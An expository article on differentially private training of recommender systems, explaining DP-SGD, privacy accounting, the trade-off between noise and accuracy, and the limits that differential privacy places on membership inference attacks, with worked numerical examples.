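# Differentially private training of recommender systems: accuracy cost, protection against attacks, and comparison with regularisation

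## Recommenders, what they can leak, and differential privacy

A recommender system picks the few items from a large catalogue that a particular person is most likely to want. Video services, shops and advertising networks use these systems. Most of them learn from interactions, which are recorded events, such as clicks, ratings or purchases, that each link one user to one item. The usual technique is called collaborative filtering because it uses many people's records to make predictions for each person.

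That pooling creates a privacy problem. When a video service trains a recommender on its customers' viewing histories, the model retains some information about them. Someone who studies its recommendations, or obtains the model itself, may be able to work out that a given customer's history, or a particular film in it, was in the training data. The service can train with differential privacy, usually through an algorithm called DP-SGD, which caps each record's influence on the model and adds random noise. This puts a provable limit on what anyone can learn about a record, but it makes the recommendations worse. The service can instead regularise, which means training the model to fit individual records less closely. Regularisation tends to reduce accuracy less but gives no such guarantee. The service can also do neither and accept the risk of an attack. To choose between these options, it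 needs to know how much the noise reduces accuracy and how much protection regularisation alone would provide.

### How a recommender learns

The raw material is a table with one row per user and one column per item, nearly all of it blank. Here is a toy version, with ratings from one to five:

| | Thriller | Romance | Romantic thriller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Chloe | 4 | 4 | ? |

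Matrix factorisation gives every user and every item a short vector of numbers, and predicts a rating as the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. With two numbers per vector, training on the eight known ratings could produce (2, 0) for the thriller, (0, 2) for the romance and (1, 1) for the romantic thriller, with (2.5, 0.5) for Ana, (1, 2) for Ben and (2, 2) for Chloe. These vectors reproduce every known rating exactly and predict 2×1 + 2×1 = 4 for Chloe's missing rating of the romantic thriller.

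Chloe's predicted rating of 4 depends on Ana's and Ben's ratings. If Ana had given the romantic thriller a 5 instead of a 3, an exact fit would predict about 4.9 for Chloe. So a stranger who saw Chloe's prediction and knew the other ratings could work out Ana's. In a table with millions of rows, a single rating usually changes predictions far less than this, but the example is fairly realistic for an item that only three people have rated.

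Real systems do not fit the table exactly. The usual objective, as Chien, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Private Alternating Least Squares*, write it, is to choose user vectors u and item vectors v that minimise

Σ (M_ij − u_i·v_j)² + λ (Σ‖u_i‖² + Σ‖v_j‖²),

where M_ij is user i's rating of item j and the first sum runs over the known cells. The second term penalises long vectors, and λ sets how heavily.

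Most services see clicks and purchases far more often than ratings, so the table holds ones and blanks, and a blank is ambiguous: the person may dislike the film or may never have heard of it. Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), which Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) introduced in *BPR*, deals with this by training on comparisons. Each training example is a triple of a user u, an item i that u has touched and an item j that u has not, and training maximises

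Σ ln σ(x_ui − x_uj) − λ‖Θ‖²,

where x is the model's score for a user and an item, σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and Θ stands for all the parameters. The BPR paper also has a neat objection to the older habit of filling the blanks with zeros. The blanks are exactly the cells the system will later have to rank, so a model flexible enough to fit the filled-in table perfectly would score all of them zero and could rank nothing. Only regularisation rescues it. Recommenders, in other words, already need some regularisation for the sake of accuracy, before privacy comes into it.

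Neural collaborative filtering (NCF) replaces the dot product with a small neural network that takes the user and item vectors as input (He, Liao and colleagues, 2017, *Neural Collaborative Filtering*). It is trained on the observed interactions as ones and a random sample of the blanks as zeros. NCF became a standard baseline, perhaps undeservedly. In *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) returned to the original test on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They found that a carefully tuned dot product put the right film in the top ten for 72.9% of users, against 70.9% for NCF's combined model. A privacy result obtained on NCF may therefore not apply to the most accurate recommender available.

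A variational autoencoder (VAE) processes a user's entire click history at once. *Variational Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering* (Liang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which an encoder network turns that history into a probability distribution over short vectors. The model draws one vector from the distribution, and a decoder network turns it into a probability for every item in the catalogue. Training raises the probability of the items the user clicked, while a penalty, weighted by a number β, keeps the encoder's distribution close to a standard normal distribution. The penalty is a regulariser, and Liang and colleagues got their best results with β below its textbook value of 1.

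Advertising systems mostly predict how likely a person is to click on a particular advertisement now. *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) describes DLRM, Facebook's design. Each categorical feature, such as user, advertisement or website, has an embedding table, a matrix with one learned vector per possible value. For each impression, the model looks up the relevant rows, takes dot products between all pairs of them, and passes the results through a neural network that outputs a probability. The user and item vectors of matrix factorisation are two such tables. In industry, the tables are far larger than the rest of the model. *Embedding Compression in Recommender Systems* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites 10 terabytes of them in the advertising system of the Chinese search company Baidu. Each training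 example uses only a few rows, and the row for a rare value may be learned from very few people's data.

An important difference for privacy is that BPR, NCF and click prediction build each training example around a single event, whereas the VAE uses a person's complete history as one example.

### Measuring accuracy

Researchers typically test a recommender that produces lists by hiding one item from each user's history, training on the rest, and checking where the model ranks the hidden item. The hit ratio HR@k is the share of users whose hidden item is in the top k. NDCG@k also accounts for position by averaging a score over users. The score is 1/log₂(r + 1) for a hidden item at rank r if r is at most k, and zero otherwise. If three users' hidden items rank 1st, 3rd and 15th, HR@10 is 2/3, or about 0.67, and NDCG@10 is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5.

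A useful baseline for these scores is a list of the most popular films, the same for everybody, which reached an HR@10 of 0.45 in the MovieLens comparison by Rendle, Krichene and colleagues. A private recommender that scored 0.45 on this test would do no better than that list. The test is also easy, since the model ranks the hidden film against only 100 random others.

Click predictors are measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked impression above a randomly chosen unclicked one. AUC loss is one minus AUC. If two clicked advertisements score 0.30 and 0.08, and three unclicked ones score 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, the model orders five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUC loss is 1/6, or about 0.17. Random guessing gives an AUC loss of 0.5. Companies care about very small changes, and the embedding survey by Li, Guo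 and colleagues repeats an industry warning that a 0.1% drop in prediction accuracy can mean a large drop in revenue.

### What can leak, and to whom

Researchers study membership inference more than any other attack. The attacker has a candidate and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. At user level, the candidate is a person. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) made the first attempt on recommenders in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*. Their attacker sees the target's history and the items the service recommends to the target, but not the model's inner workings. The attack reveals only that the service trained on this person's data. That is close to harmless for a film site, but much more serious if the recommender was trained on people with a particular illness, the kind of case Zhang and colleagues have in mind. They also note that customers can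 run the attack on themselves to check whether a company used their data.

The results of membership inference experiments depend heavily on who counts as a non-member. Early experiments assumed that non-members were newcomers with no history, to whom the service shows a generic list of popular items. Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Recommendation Based Membership Inference Attack Against Hybrid-Based Recommender Systems*, object that an established customer can also be a non-member, for instance by opting out of data collection. An attack that separates members from newcomers may be detecting little more than whether recommendations are personalised.

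Interaction-level membership inference tries to determine whether a specific user-item pair, such as one user's purchase of one item, was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes this from guessing that the user likes the item. Recommenders are built to predict tastes and can do so from other people's records, as in the toy table for Chloe, so a correct guess about a user's taste does not show that a specific record was used in training.

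In training-data extraction, the attacker starts without a candidate record and tries to recover the records themselves. In model copying, the attacker queries the service many times and trains a surrogate model to return the same lists. This steals the company's work rather than anyone's history, but He, Chen and colleagues describe an attack that first copies the model and then looks for training-set members using the copy's internal scores, which are hidden in the original.

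How much an attacker can do depends on what they can access. Another customer sees at most lists of recommendations, which is called black-box access. Someone who holds the model, such as a business partner, a dishonest employee or a thief, can read the embedding tables directly, which is called white-box access. The operator of a central service has everyone's raw data. In federated training, the data stay on people's phones and the phones send only model updates, but the server's operator can still see which item vectors each phone changes and guess from that what its owner has been watching.

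Some items in a history reveal more than others. Recommendation data have a long tail, and *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack against Recommender Systems with Long-tailed Distribution* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) follows the common convention of calling the most popular 20% of items the head and the rest the tail. Its example is a medical recommender, where learning that a patient was treated for HIV is far more damaging than learning that the patient was treated for flu. Rare items also help identify people, since an obscure documentary may single out a household in a way that a film watched by millions does not.

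Removing one person's data hardly moves an item's vector if ten thousand people shaped it, but takes away a third of the evidence if only three did. Theorists measure this effect with a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model trained with an example gets that example right, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this score and reviews theory which holds that, on long-tailed data, a model cannot do well on rare cases without some memorising. The records most in need of hiding are therefore also the ones the model most depends on. However, Zhong and colleagues found that tail interactions are harder to detect than head interactions for an attacker who sees only recommendation lists, because the attacker also has little information about rare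 items.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns "left a mark" into something one can calculate. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as a training run with noise in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra unit of data. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

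and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, whatever comes out of training would have been almost as likely to come out without that unit. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller numbers mean a stronger guarantee.

If δ is zero and a telltale output has a 1% chance of appearing without Ana's data, its chance of appearing with her data is at most about 1.1% when ε = 0.1 and 2.7% when ε = 1. When ε = 10, the factor e^ε is about 22,000, so the inequality allows any probability up to 100%.

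The term δ allows some slack in the privacy guarantee. Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, describe it as a bound on the probability that the guarantee fails. A procedure that published the complete history of one customer, chosen at random from n, would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n, so a sensible δ is well below 1/n.

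The toy table shows why differential privacy requires noise. Exact fitting always predicts 4 for Chloe if Ana's rating was 3, and 4.9 if it was 5. Changing that one record therefore lowers the probability of predicting 4 from one to zero, which no finite ε allows unless δ is 1, a value that makes the guarantee meaningless.

### Whose data, and hidden from whom

The definition of differential privacy does not specify the unit of data, so a guarantee is hard to interpret unless the unit is stated. Interaction-level privacy protects a single click or rating, while user-level privacy protects everything one person contributed. User-level privacy is much harder to achieve, but it is closer to what most people would mean by "private" because, as Chien and colleagues note, one person's ratings are correlated and can together identify that person.

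A guarantee for each interaction implies a weaker guarantee for each user. If a procedure has ε = 0.1 for each interaction (with δ = 0), then for somebody with 100 interactions the guarantee adds up to ε = 10, and the factor is again 22,000. *Differentially Private Matrix Completion Revisited* (2017) criticises most earlier work on private matrix factorisation for protecting only single ratings, since extending those results to whole users gave meaningless bounds. Two papers can therefore both report ε = 1 but provide very different levels of protection.

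A separate choice is where to add the noise. In the central model, the service collects the raw data, trains with noise and releases the result, so customers have to trust the service. Local differential privacy removes the need for that trust because each device randomises its data before sending it. For a yes-or-no entry such as "watched this film", the device can send the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, and the opposite otherwise. With data from a million devices, the service can still estimate how many people watched the film. But local noise badly distorts sparse tables, because the device also flips blank entries. Somebody who has watched 50 films out of a catalogue of 10,000 would appear to have watched about 2,700 others, even with only interaction-level protection.

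Taken literally, user-level privacy in the central model would require Chloe's own recommendations to look almost the same whether or not the service had her history, which would make them useless to her. Joint differential privacy relaxes this requirement by applying the inequality above only to A₋ᵢ, which is everything the system outputs to people other than user i. What everybody else sees must barely depend on user i's data, but user i's own list may depend on it freely. Chien and colleagues achieve this by adding noise when they compute the item vectors, which all users share, and then computing each user's vector from that user's own ratings without noise. They regard the relaxation as necessary for any non-trivial recommendation with user-level privacy.

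Joint privacy protects Chloe from other customers and from people who study the shared item vectors, but not from someone who can see her own recommendations. The attacker in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues reads the target's list of recommendations, so joint privacy gives no guarantee against that attack.

### Regularisation

Regularisers are mainly meant to stop a model from fitting its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. They also matter for privacy, because a model that fits individual records less closely should reveal less about them. An L2 penalty, the λ term in the formulas above, increases the training loss when parameters are large. Dropout switches off a random part of the input or the network at each training step. Liang and colleagues found that without it, a plain autoencoder tended to put all its probability on the items a user had already clicked.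 Early stopping ends training when accuracy on held-back data stops improving. Label smoothing replaces the targets 1 and 0 with values such as 0.9 and 0.1, so that completely certain predictions no longer minimise the loss.

Adversarial regularisation is the kind that aims at privacy directly. The designer trains a simulated attacker alongside the recommender, and penalises the recommender whenever that attacker can tell members from non-members. Zhong and colleagues built such a defence, called RGL, against their own attack. The designer has to guess what the real attacker will do, and the defence may fail if the guess is wrong. They report that RGL still worked when the simulated attacker had a different network architecture from the real one, but the simulation still imitated an attack they already knew about.

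## How DP-SGD trains a recommender

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual way to train a recommender. It takes a small batch of records, works out which change to the model's parameters would reduce the error on those records, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats this thousands of times. A record that fits the model badly can cause a large change, and the trained model may then reveal that record. DP-SGD limits the change that any one record can cause, then adds enough random noise to hide a change of that size. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) set out the standard form of the algorithm.

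### One training step

Suppose the unit of privacy is a single interaction and the training set has N interactions. Each training step starts by drawing a batch with Poisson sampling, which includes each interaction independently with probability q = B/N, where B is the intended batch size. The actual batch size therefore varies a little from step to step.

Next, the algorithm computes a separate gradient g(x) for each interaction x in the batch. The gradient has one number per model parameter, which gives how fast the error on x rises as that parameter increases. Ordinary SGD needs only the average of these gradients. DP-SGD has to measure the length ‖g(x)‖ of each one so that it can shorten the long ones:

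clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖).

A gradient shorter than the clipping norm C stays as it is, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length C. The algorithm then adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divides by B:

g̃ = (1/B) · ( Σ clip(g(x)) + N(0, σ²C²I) ).

Finally, DP-SGD updates the parameters, θ ← θ − η·g̃, where the learning rate η sets the step size, and then draws a new batch.

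In the toy table, Ana rates the romantic thriller 3. If, partway through training, her vector is (2.5, 0.5) and the film's is (0.8, 0.8), the model predicts 2.4. The gradient of the squared error is (−3, −0.6) for the film's vector, (−0.96, −0.96) for Ana's, and zero for everything else. The length of the whole gradient is about 3.3. With C = 1, clipping divides the gradient by 3.3, which leaves about (−0.90, −0.18) for the film. If σ = 1, the noise on each of those two numbers has a standard deviation of 1, which is larger than either of them. Someone who saw the noisy sum could not tell with any confidence whether it included Ana's rating. The film's vector can still improve over time if many people's ratings push it the same way, because their contributions add up while the noise partly cancels.

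The formula divides by the intended batch size for a reason. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, warn that the actual size might leak private information, since it depends on which records are in the data. It also matters that the noise goes on the sum, before the division. Parsarad and Wagner print the formula with the same noise added to the average, which, read literally, would be 256 times as much noise at a batch size of 256. (Opacus, the software library they used, adds it to the sum.)

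DP-SGD also adds noise to every parameter at every step. An item's vector receives fresh noise even when nobody in the batch rated that item, because leaving the vector unchanged would reveal that nobody had. Some methods for very large embedding tables skip part of this noise. Computation on the noisy gradient cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, so a designer can use a more elaborate optimiser, such as Adam.

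### From noise to a privacy budget

The privacy budget depends on the noise multiplier σ, the sampling probability q and the number of steps T. It does not depend on the clipping norm C, because the noise scales with C.

In a single step, Ana's rating can shift the sum by at most C. In units of C, an attacker therefore has to distinguish a bell curve centred on 0 from one centred on 1, both with standard deviation σ. If σ = 1 and the attacker observes a 2, that value is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely with Ana's rating in the batch as without it. The privacy loss is the logarithm of this ratio, here 1.5. But if q = 0.01, her rating has only a 1% chance of being in the batch. The ratio is then 0.99 + 0.01 × 4.5, or about 1.03, and the privacy loss is only about 0.03. Random sampling therefore provides a lot of protection, as long as the attacker does not know who was in the batch. *Rényi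 Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (Mironov, Talwar and Zhang, 2019) proved that this one-dimensional comparison covers the worst case, however many parameters the model has.

Over many steps the privacy losses add up, and a privacy accountant is a method for bounding the total. The crudest one adds up the worst case for every step. Wang and Tang (2017), in *Differentially Private Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, did this for an early recommender based on similarities between items, and the noise they added at each step had to grow in proportion to the number of steps. That is wasteful, because the loss is random. In some steps the noise happens to make Ana's rating look absent, and the loss is negative. Abadi and colleagues proved that, for small enough ε, it suffices to choose

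σ ≥ c · q · √(T ln(1/δ)) / ε

for some constant c. Four times as many steps then need only twice the noise.

To get an actual number, most DP-SGD software has used a measure that Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, introduced. Let P be the distribution of outputs with the record and Q the distribution without it. For any order α above 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

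where E_Q is the average over outputs drawn from Q. A larger α gives more weight to rare outputs that reveal a lot. The accountant bounds D_α for one step, multiplies by T to get a total R(α), and converts the total with ε = R(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). It tries many values of α and keeps the smallest ε.

For example, a training run might have q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, which is 100 epochs, or passes through the data. Mironov and colleagues proved that D_α for one step is at most 2αq²/σ², provided that q is below 0.2, σ is at least 4 and α is not too large. Over 10,000 steps, this bound adds up to 0.125α. The best choice of α is about 10.6, which gives ε ≈ 2.5. For the same run, Abadi and colleagues calculated the same quantity numerically, without the simplified bound, and got ε ≈ 1.26, while the best general theorem before their work gave 9.34.

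Rényi accounting still overestimates ε. Newer accountants, known as privacy loss distribution (PLD) and privacy loss random variable (PRV) accountants, track the entire distribution of the privacy loss. Since the losses of separate steps add, the distribution of the total is the convolution of the distributions for each step, which a fast Fourier transform can compute quickly. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, developed the PRV version that Parsarad and Wagner used, and obtained upper and lower bounds on ε that nearly coincide. They note that lowering the computed ε from 2 to 1 can allow four times as many epochs within the same budget. They also found that an accountant based on the central limit theorem can greatly underestimate ε, so its figures are not safe to rely on. Denison, Ghazi and colleagues (2023), in *Private Ad Modeling with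 DP-SGD*, compared Rényi with PLD accounting on a click predictor. PLD accounting allowed less noise for the same ε, and accuracy improved at every budget they tried, most of all at small ε.

These calculations assume Poisson sampling, but most training software shuffles the data and splits it into fixed-size batches. Abadi and colleagues note that shuffling is common in practice, and assume Poisson sampling to simplify the analysis. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that the true guarantee under shuffling can be substantially weaker than the calculated one. In a follow-up, *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained click predictors on about 46 million advertising records with both kinds of sampling. At the same σ, the private models were about equally accurate. When the noise was set to give the same guarantee, shuffling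 did worse at small ε, because it needed more noise, and slightly better at large ε. They also showed how to do Poisson sampling on datasets too large to fit in memory, but *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large implementations still favour shuffling because it is more efficient. A published ε may therefore be too low if the software shuffled the data.

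The reported privacy loss may also be too low because it covers only the final training run. Trying twenty learning rates and keeping the best model uses the data twenty times. Denison and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore the privacy loss from this tuning, as most earlier work does.

### Clipping bias, noise variance and batch size

Clipping biases the gradient. Suppose two people's ratings each push a film's score up by 0.5, and a third person's rating pushes it down by 3. The sum is −2, so the score should fall. If clipping limits each person's push to C = 1, the third push shrinks to −1, the sum becomes 0, and the score doesn't change. More data of the same kind would not help, since 2,000 pushes of 0.5 and 1,000 pushes of −3 would also cancel out after clipping.

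Noise adds variance to the gradient but no bias. Raising the clipping threshold C reduces the bias from clipping but increases the noise, which has standard deviation σC, so the best C depends on the privacy budget. In Denison and colleagues' click predictor, raising C from 1 to 3 at ε = 8 improved the AUC from 0.753 to 0.763, while C = 30 reduced it to 0.747. At ε = 0.5, which requires a larger σ, C = 30 gave an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing.

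Larger batches reduce the variance. Räisä and colleagues set C = 1 and rescale the sum over a batch, G, by 1/q to estimate the sum over the full dataset. The variance of each coordinate is then

Var(G)/q² + (σ/q)².

The first term comes from sampling the batch and shrinks as the batch grows. The second is the privacy noise. A larger q increases the denominator, but it also weakens the protection from random sampling, so σ has to rise. Räisä and colleagues proved that, for a fixed and very large number of steps, σ becomes proportional to q and the two effects cancel. With fewer steps, they calculated that σ rises more slowly than q, so a larger batch also reduces the privacy noise. They conclude that the benefit of small batches is less computation, since they process fewer records in the same number of steps.

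If the number of epochs is fixed instead, a larger batch means fewer steps. Denison and colleagues calculated that the noise on the average gradient then keeps falling even beyond a million records per batch, but a neural network needs a minimum number of steps to learn anything.

### Why rarely rated items suffer

Parsarad and Wagner's filtered version of the MovieLens-1M dataset has 835,614 ratings, and they use 80% of them, about 668,000, for training. With batches of 256, an epoch takes about 2,611 steps. For example, a film might have 20 training ratings and a vector of eight numbers, the size they use for matrix factorisation within NCF.

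Each of the 20 ratings enters about one batch per epoch and contributes a gradient of length C at most. Over the epoch, the film's gradients can therefore add up to about 20C, and only if they all point the same way. Meanwhile, each of the eight numbers receives noise with standard deviation σC in all 2,611 steps. Independent noise accumulates with the square root of the number of steps, so the total noise on the vector has a typical length of

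√8 × √2,611 × σC ≈ 145σC.

With σ = 1, that is about seven times the largest possible signal. A film with 3,000 ratings receives the same noise, but its signal can reach 3,000C, about twenty times the noise. (The learning rate and the division by the batch size scale both equally.)

With batches of 16,384, an epoch takes only about 41 steps, and the noise accumulates to about 18σC. But q is now 64 times as large, so σ has to rise to keep the same ε. Under the square-root rule of Abadi and colleagues it would rise eightfold, and 8 × 18 brings the noise back to about 145, with no gain at all. However, their proof covers only values of ε below a constant times q²T, which is about 0.0004 here for the smaller batch. At ordinary budgets, σ for small batches cannot be as low as the rule suggests. Ana's rating has a 63% chance of entering at least one batch in the epoch, and would stand out there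 if the noise were much smaller than C. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the mathematics of the sampled Gaussian gives these ranges:

| One epoch | Batch 256 | Batch 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2,611 | 41 |
| Accumulated noise | 145σC | 18σC |
| σ needed | between 0.6 and 1.0 | between 1.1 and 1.5 |
| Noise at that σ | 87C to 145C | 20C to 27C |
| Largest signal, film with 20 ratings | 20C | 20C |
| Largest signal, film with 3,000 ratings | 3,000C | 3,000C |

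The larger batch cuts the noise by a factor of at least three, but the noise on the rare film is still as large as the strongest signal its ratings could give. Training for more epochs helps up to a point, because the signal grows in proportion to the number of epochs and the noise at first grows more slowly.

This rough calculation leaves out the gradients that the film receives when the sampler picks it as a blank. It also ignores the fact that later steps partly correct earlier noise. But 20C is a high estimate of the signal, because people disagree about films and each clipped gradient covers the user's vector and the network's weights as well as the film's vector.

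### Protecting everything one person contributed

For user-level privacy, the algorithm samples people instead of interactions. It adds up the gradients of all the interactions X_u of each sampled person u, and clips the total:

clip( Σ_{x in X_u} g(x) ).

The rest of the step is the same. The accountant now uses the probability of sampling a person, and the resulting ε covers that person's complete history.

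The drawback is that the combined gradient from all of a person's interactions can have a length of at most C. The 6,038 users in the filtered MovieLens data have about 111 training ratings each. If a person's ratings produce gradients of equal length for 111 different films, each gradient can have a length of at most C/√111, or about 0.095C. The gradients from the rare film's 20 ratings then add up to at most about 2C, a tenth of the earlier signal, while the noise is the same for a given σ and number of steps.

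A designer can also cap the number of interactions per person. Chien and colleagues' method, private alternating least squares, needs a cap because it limits the size of each contribution separately, so somebody with thousands of ratings would otherwise have far more influence than the noise could hide. When the algorithm clips a person's total to C, the guarantee holds without a cap, but a cap still affects how much each rating can contribute. With 25 ratings per person, each can have a length of C/5. If the service picks the 25 at random, the rare film keeps four or five of its ratings and its signal falls to about 0.9C. If the service keeps each person's least popular films, the rare film may keep all 20 ratings and its signal may reach 4C. Selecting by popularity requires the service to estimate popularity privately too, since the counts also come from people's data.

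Ordinary DP-SGD gives user-level privacy when it trains a variational autoencoder, because each training example is one person's full history. The same algorithm protects a single rating in NCF and a single labelled example in the click predictors of Denison and colleagues.

### The user's own vector

In matrix factorisation and NCF, Ana's user vector receives gradients only from her own interactions. Without her data, the vector would contain only its random starting values and noise, so a version that satisfied user-level privacy could not contain much information about her taste. Suppose an obscure documentary has a 0.3% chance of appearing in her top ten without her history. At ε = 1, her history can raise that chance to about 0.8% at most, even if she has watched every similar film. This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so no training method can avoid it.

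A user's vector can be more useful under interaction-level privacy, but most users, like rare films, have too few ratings to give a strong signal relative to the noise. With batches of 256, the average user's 111 ratings give a signal of at most 111C per epoch, while the noise is about 145σC.

The usual solution is joint differential privacy, with noise only in the parameters that everyone shares. *Private Matrix Factorization with Public Item Features* (2023), for instance, defines the protected output as the vectors for items and their features. The service can send these to each person's device, which computes its owner's vector. In the toy table, Chloe's device would compute (2, 2) from her two ratings of 4. If the noise in training had moved the romantic thriller from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.8), the device would predict a rating of 3.8 instead of 4. The noisy item vectors make Chloe's recommendations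 slightly worse, but the device can still make full use of her own ratings.

The guarantee holds only while nobody else sees the user vectors. The service can also compute them on its own servers, which is simpler, but it then has to protect them like any other personal data. If a thief copies the table of vectors, the guarantee does not cover what Ana's row reveals about her.

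## What the guarantee proves about attacks

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Ana's rating of the romantic thriller was in the training data. The attacker studies the trained model, or anything computed from it, and guesses "member" or "non-member". Let S be the set of models that lead to the guess "member". The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that training produces a model in S when the rating is in the data. The false positive rate (FPR) is the same probability when the rating is not in the data. The definition of differential privacy compares exactly these two probabilities, so

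TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The argument uses nothing about the attacker except S. The limit therefore holds for attacks that nobody has invented yet, for any amount of computing power, and for an attacker who already knows every other record. The same reasoning for the guess "non-member", with the two datasets swapped, gives a mirror inequality:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

On a balanced test, with equal numbers of members and non-members, the attacker's accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

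accuracy ≤ (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1).

Earlier papers gave looser bounds on the attacker's advantage, TPR − FPR. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) bounded it by e^ε − 1. At ε = 1 that is 1.7, which rules out nothing because the advantage cannot exceed 1. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) used the first inequality above to lower the bound to 1 − e^−ε, or 0.63, for negligible δ. Using both inequalities lowers it to 0.46.

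With δ small enough to ignore, the limits are:

| ε | Highest accuracy, balanced test | Highest TPR at 5% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 13.6% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 99.4% | 14.8% |

A balanced test also makes attacks look more reliable than they are when members are rare, because the attacker starts with even odds. Seeing the model can multiply the odds that a candidate is a member by at most e^ε. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, an attacker who guesses "member" can be at most 2.7% sure at ε = 1, 17% sure at ε = 3 and 60% sure at ε = 5.

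### Why a budget above 3 proves little

At ε = 3 the guarantee allows an attacker to be right up to 95% of the time, and at ε = 10 up to 99.995%. Some private procedures leak that much. For example, under local differential privacy with ε = 3, a phone's yes-or-no report is true 95% of the time, so an attacker can reach the limit by believing the report.

DP-SGD leaks less than this at the same ε because its noise is Gaussian. If every record takes part in every step, the attacker has to tell apart two bell curves whose centres are √T/σ standard deviations apart. For ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that distance is about 0.72. The best possible accuracy is then 64%, and the best TPR at 5% FPR is 18%, compared with 95% for both in the table. Even at ε = 10, the distance is only 2 and the best possible accuracy is 84%.

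The two sets of limits differ because a single pair (ε, δ) only summarises a whole curve of possible error rates. In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) use the full curve and attribute the weak results at large ε to the conversion from ε to risk rather than to differential privacy itself. Outsiders can calculate the stronger limit if a service publishes σ, q and T alongside ε, but have to use the table if it publishes only ε.

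Measured leakage is usually lower still. Erlingsson and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on shopping data with ε = 10 and found 7.8% of members at a 5% FPR, where blind guessing finds 5%. With the crudest privacy accounting, the same model would have had ε = 8,421. Part of the gap arises because the attack was simple and only compared the model's error on each candidate with its average training error. The rest arises because ε allows for an attacker who sees the noisy gradient at every step and knows all the other records, and for a target record that no real customer would ever produce. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) gives an artificial example in which such an attacker reaches the calculated limit exactly. Better accounting therefore cannot remove the gap without also assuming a weaker attacker or more ordinary data.

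An experiment can also appear to break the limit. Erlingsson and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every training image starts with a black pixel and every test image with a white one. An attacker can separate the two sets perfectly by looking at that pixel, without learning anything from the model. The inequalities compare training with and without the same record, so they don't apply to a test where members and non-members are different kinds of people, such as established customers and newcomers.

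### From one rating to one person

All these limits apply to one unit of data, such as a single rating. The average user in Parsarad and Wagner's filtered MovieLens data has about 138 ratings. If Ana has that many and a service trains on them with ε = 1 per rating, removing one rating can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e. Removing all 138 can change it by a factor of up to e^138, or about 10⁶⁰, so the guarantee for Ana as a person is ε = 138.

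This calculation, known as group privacy, also increases δ. Ganesh quotes the general rule that an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record becomes (kε, k·e^{kε}·δ) for k records. For Ana's δ to be 10⁻⁵, the service would need a δ of about 10⁻⁶⁷ for each rating. With any ordinary δ for each rating, the rule gives Ana a δ far above 1, so it provides no guarantee.

Ganesh's method avoids the problem with δ. It tracks how many of a person's k records are in each batch and calculates the privacy loss for the whole group directly. In a test with 2,000 steps and q = 0.01, the resulting ε grew almost in proportion to k, while the ε from the general rule grew exponentially. But the ε from Ganesh's method never fell below k times the value for one record. For Ana, this method would still give an ε of at least 138.

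That figure assumes that all 138 gradients point in the same direction, which is unlikely for 138 different films. If they were at right angles to each other, their sum would be about 12 (√138) times as long as one gradient. Even then, in the full-batch example with ε = 1 per rating and δ = 10⁻⁵, an attacker who knew Ana's whole history could tell with 94% accuracy whether the service had trained on it.

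People who contribute more also get less protection. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives this unevenness as a reason to protect whole users. In the company emails it uses, the median sender wrote two messages and the most active wrote 5,049. With ε = 1 per message, basic group privacy gives the median sender ε = 2 and the most active one ε = 5,049.

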